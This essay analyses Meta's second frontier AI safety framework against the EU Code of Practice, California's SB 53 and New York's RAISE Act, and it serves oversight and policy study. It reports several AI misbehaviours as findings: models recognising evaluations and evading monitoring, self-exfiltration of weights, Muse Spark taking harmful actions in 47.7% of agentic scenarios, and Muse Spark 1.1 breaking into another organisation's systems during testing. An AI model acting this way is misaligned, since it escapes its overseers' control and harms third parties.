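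The first framework contained no numerical cutoffs for capabilities, but the second has several. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If its success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats the model as high risk, and won't deploy it, until it has run harder and more realistic tests. This trigger is sensitive. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a challenge only 13% of the time will solve it at least once in ten tries with probability

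1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75

The criteria for safeguards are less demanding. Meta's example uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. A model must respond safely to at least 80% of them, or at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. Meta says it may raise these thresholds for more capable models.

### Loss of control and who decides

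For loss of control, Meta concentrates on two failures: being unable to evaluate a model reliably before deployment, and being unable to monitor it afterwards. Its first tests check, for example, whether a model can complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can pursue a second task without doing worse at the one it was given. If a model passes any of these tests, Meta tests whether it can recognise an evaluation or a monitoring system and evade detection.

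This improves on the earlier framework, in which every scenario involved a human attacker, but it is still narrower than the safety chapter. Meta treats a model copying its own weights out of the company, or acquiring money and computing power, as an emerging risk that needs more research before it can be measured. The chapter already requires signatories to guard against a model copying itself out.

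The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and a Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's risk level. The director carries out the assessments and prepares the reports under Wang's supervision, and Wang approves releases. An internal governance team reviews how well the company manages risk, and the board oversees compliance.

Wang takes the danger seriously, at least in public. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). But he also runs the organisation that builds the models, and the director who might disagree with him works for him. Staff can report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate. However, every report eventually reaches Wang and the director, even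 if it is about one of them.

### What became looser

Version 2 changes the action at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", which removes, at least on its face, the promise to halt development that Stelling and colleagues had praised. The change is smaller than it looks, because the old framework already let Meta resume work once it had adequate safeguards. Under version 2, Meta may continue developing a critical model only after it has completed its risk assessment and shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which in most cases would mean a pause.

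The wording does leave more room for argument than the earlier "stop". In its summary of the thresholds, Meta requires catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels" for further development. A manager who wanted to keep training could argue that the risks met that condition.

For models at the high risk level, the new framework replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Both versions allowed Meta to release such a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta released Muse Spark, which reached the high level before safeguards, the day after the date on the new framework, but it didn't need the new wording to do so.

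The security rules also became less specific. In 2025 Meta promised to restrict high-risk models to a core research team and critical ones to a small number of experts. Version 2 replaces these limits with "heightened access controls" and keeps the qualification that protection for critical models must be "commercially practicable".

### The Superintelligence Scaling Framework

By October 2026 Meta had a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which it named in *Muse Wonder* (2026), the announcement of its most capable models. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Muse Wonder model card assesses cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control, and uses the same risk levels as version 2. Meta therefore seems to have kept the basic structure without adding manipulation as a risk category.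 The model card doesn't show whether the new framework has stricter rules on outside evaluation, incidents or reports to regulators.

The verdicts below are for version 2, which governed the Muse Spark releases. They use the same standard as the comparison with the July 2025 framework. Safety mitigations were already present and are not shown.

| Commitment | Verdict, 2025 to 2026 | What Meta added | What is still missing |
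|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Partial → present | A yearly review and a public change log | Nothing major |
| 2. Risk identification | Partial, unchanged | Loss of control | Manipulation; tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 3. Risk analysis | Partial, unchanged | Numerical triggers for deeper testing | Mandatory outside evaluation |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Partial, unchanged | Sample numerical criteria | A stated safety margin; forecasts of when models will reach higher risk levels |
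| 6. Security | Partial, unchanged | A baseline of controls, with an overview in each report | A statement of which attackers Meta aims to keep out |
| 7. Model Report | Absent → partial | Public reports that justify each release | Delivery to the AI Office by a fixed date |
| 8. Responsibility | Partial → present | Named officials, internal review, channels for staff | Nothing the chapter strictly requires |
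| 9. Serious incidents | Absent → partial | An incident response programme | Deadlines and a named authority |
| 10. Records and publication | Partial, unchanged | Much more published detail | A period for keeping records |

The verdict on responsibility is generous, because the framework does not name a senior executive outside research and products to monitor risk. However, Meta's internal governance team does some of that work.

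### The four main gaps

Version 2 comes close to explaining why Meta leaves out manipulation. It still requires a catastrophic harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, but adds that some serious harms unfold gradually and that Meta handles those through other safety processes. It doesn't mention manipulation, but a model that slowly shifts the opinions of millions of people would fit the description. Meta tests its models for social engineering and for flattering their users, but neither test would reveal whether a model could influence a large population.

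Under its framework, Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate", so it can choose whether to have each model tested independently. In practice it has used several. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined Muse Spark and found that the model recognised evaluations more often than any other Apollo had observed. Meta published that result in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, even though the result raises doubts about Meta's own tests.

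The framework doesn't mention the AI Office. Meta plans to send "relevant authorities" a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, but only "as appropriate". The AI Office can read Meta's public reports, which contain much of what belongs in a Model Report but have to omit some details. Meta says it doesn't describe all of Muse Spark's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because doing so would weaken them. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but it doesn't apply to a regulator that must keep them confidential.

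Meta promises to report critical incidents "as appropriate", without the deadlines a signatory would face. After Meta disclosed in August 2026 that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during testing, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company whether it had told any federal agency. People outside Meta cannot tell from the framework whether the company has reported such an incident.

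### Did Meta publish the reports it promised?

Meta promised a preparedness report for each frontier release "in a timely manner". It has mostly kept that promise, but the reports for two of its most important models were delayed.

| Model | Release in 2026 | What Meta published |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | A full report dated 28 April |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | A full report on the same day |
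| Muse Glimmer | August | Risk ratings in the model card |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | A model card at launch, with a full report to follow |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, posted the day Muse Spark came out, calls version 2 more rigorous and mentions the Muse Spark report. The published report is dated 20 days later, so anyone who used the model before then had to trust Meta's summary of the results. Meta might still have met the Code's deadline, because the delay was 14 business days and a signatory acting in good faith can have 15 if it immediately sends the AI Office an interim report.

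Meta also published a separate report, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a version of Muse Spark that uses several agents at once. Fortune (2026) covered the release of Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, the date on the model's report. Meta listed the ratings for the open-weight Glimmer in *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Glimmer may not count as a frontier model, in which case Meta had not promised a full report.

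Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August, according to IntuitionLabs, and version 1.3 came later. The framework requires a new report for an update only if Meta used substantially more computing power, the model crossed a risk threshold, or its dangerous capabilities materially increased. Meta decides whether an update meets those conditions, so outsiders can't easily tell when a report is missing.

Muse Wonder is the more important test because it is Meta's most capable model. Meta launched it with a model card and wrote that a full report "will be available soon", as Pogorelec noted the next day. The model card gave the main risk ratings. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Wonder reached the high level for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards, and it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower. But customers could build on the model before they could read the full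 evidence for those ratings.

### What the reports contain

The Muse Spark report is more than 150 pages long. It describes the tests, compares the results with those of rival models, explains why Meta thought the release acceptable and summarises how the company protects the weights. Meta would have had to write much of this for a Model Report.

It also shows Meta applying the framework to its own disadvantage. Meta couldn't rule out that an unprotected Muse Spark would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it rated that risk high and added safeguards. Three months later, Meta reported in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a high cybersecurity risk either. The new version solved 92.9% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard hacking test, on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. It succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at a more realistic set of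 attacks, a result Meta could have cited to justify a moderate rating.

Muse Spark only narrowly met the limit on one test, Agentic Misalignment, which places a model in simulated situations where it can act on its own. The framework's sample criteria allow a model to take harmful actions in at most 50% of cases. Muse Spark did so in 47.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Meta described the result as within acceptable thresholds. It had published those thresholds the day before the release, when it could already have known the score. That doesn't show that Meta chose the limit to fit the model. But a signatory would have had to set its criteria earlier and add a safety margin, and Muse Spark would have failed with a margin of three percentage points.

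Version 1.1 scored 1.1% on the same test. Meta may have made the model much safer. But the model's score on a Google DeepMind test of how well it understands its own situation also rose, from 29.3 to 55.1, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better for that reason. When Meta followed up Apollo's findings on the first Muse Spark, it found that awareness of being tested had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

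Meta also gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users before the full release, after a preliminary risk assessment. Its framework allows this, but a signatory that did the same in the EU might breach the Code. The Code requires a full assessment before a company places a model on the market, and a trial with European users might count as doing so.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

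Two American states passed laws on frontier AI after Meta refused to sign the Code. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

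New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its duties apply from 1 January 2027, so it had no legal force when Meta wrote version 2 in early 2026. Meta still had reason to prepare for it.

| Subject | Version 2 | SB 53 | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26, or high capability | 10^26 | 10^25, from the Act |
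| Report at release | Public | Public | Confidential, to the AI Office |
| Risks from internal use | Summaries to authorities, as appropriate | Regular confidential summaries to the state | Not covered for models that never reach the market |
| Staff who raise concerns | Anonymous channel, updates, no retaliation | Anonymous channel, updates, no retaliation | Examples of a healthy risk culture |
| Loss of control | Covered | Covered | Covered |
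| Manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Required, with exceptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days |

Most of Meta's new promises have a counterpart in SB 53. The reports on internal use are the strongest evidence that Meta drew on the law, because it had little reason to invent them and the Code doesn't ask for them in this form. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers dropped the bill's requirement to disclose such assessments publicly and instead required confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office. Meta's version follows the same arrangement. Meta also uses SB 53's phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" when discussing AI that controls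 machinery.

The law may also help explain why Meta softened some of its language. In February 2025, no American law obliged Meta to keep the promises in its framework. California can now seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which is a small sum for Meta but makes a broken promise a legal matter. A lawyer reviewing the new text would have preferred "as appropriate" to a fixed deadline, and "Develop with Mitigations" to "Stop". Meta hasn't given this as its reason.

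SB 53 can't account for everything, because it may not have applied to Muse Spark. The open-weight version of the model has 42 billion active parameters. By the Commission's formula, a model of that size would reach California's threshold at

D = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^14

or about 400 trillion tokens. Meta has disclosed only that it trained Muse Spark on more than 30 trillion. Even allowing generously for later training, the model was probably well below the threshold, if the two versions are the same size. Meta nevertheless classed it as a frontier model because of its capabilities, and published a far more detailed report than California requires. SB 53 is more likely to cover Muse Wonder, which Meta built on a larger base model.

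### Signs of the EU's influence

A few passages of version 2 are closer to the Code than to SB 53. Meta promises to update the framework when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Meta's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined", and otherwise at least every twelve months. The safety chapter uses nearly the same words to require signatories to reassess their frameworks on the same grounds and at the same interval. Both texts also cover how the company expects to develop and deploy its models over the next twelve months.

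The Muse Spark report also uses terms from EU regulation, referring to "systemic risks" and "post-market monitoring" when it describes how Meta protects its weights. Meta also keeps a central inventory of where its weights are, as the chapter recommends.

Meta evidently drafted these documents with knowledge of the Code. A provider that must show alternative adequate means of compliance has reason to follow the Code where it agrees and depart from it elsewhere. A company with one global framework might also borrow good wording from any source.

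Meta's training summary for Muse Spark meets a duty under the Act that is unrelated to SB 53. The summary was last updated on 8 July 2026, according to AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026).

### Meta's politics on state AI laws

Meta refused to sign the Code, but AllMind's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a summary of an interview with the senator who wrote SB 53, lists Meta and Anthropic among the companies that supported that bill. The summary attributes the bill's wider support to its focus on transparency and self-reporting, whereas an earlier bill would have made developers liable for harm.

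The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, according to an earlier analysis by the California State Assembly, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups wanted amendments. Before the bill passed, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements made in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

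At the same time, Meta was spending money to prevent stricter laws. In August and September 2025 it set up two political committees, one for California and one for other states, and committed tens of millions of dollars to them to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. This is consistent with supporting SB 53. A company that expects some regulation may prefer a law that makes it publish its own rules to one that lets a regulator judge them, and may pay to keep stricter laws from passing.

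### Improvement, compulsion or alternative compliance

California's SB 53 best explains which gaps Meta closed. Meta published version 2 three months after the law took effect, adding most of what it required and little that appears only in the EU Code. The Code covers manipulation and requires outside evaluation and reports to the AI Office. SB 53 includes none of these, and Meta adopted none of them. Meta reportedly supported SB 53, however, so it may not have made its additions only because the law required them.

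Another possible explanation for the timing is the release of Muse Spark, Meta's first model to reach the high risk level, one day after the framework's date. A new laboratory preparing a more dangerous model would have needed better rules in any case. That need could explain the numerical tests and the detailed chemical and biological safeguards, neither of which SB 53 spells out. It explains the internal-use summaries and the 10^26 threshold less convincingly.

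I think Meta now voluntarily tests its models more thoroughly and publishes more about them than it used to. Nobody required it to publish Apollo's finding, or to include tests on which its model did much worse than its competitors' models.

Compliance by alternative means is harder to judge, because the evidence for it would be confidential. Version 2 and the public reports would support a reasonable case on evaluation and cybersecurity under Article 55. They would leave gaps on manipulation, which the Act's recitals arguably cover, and on incidents, which Article 55 covers expressly. Meta could have filled both gaps in documents it sent only to the AI Office, such as an EU incident procedure with deadlines, a separate assessment of manipulation, and a gap analysis that addresses the Code measure by measure. It could equally have sent nothing until the Commission asked.
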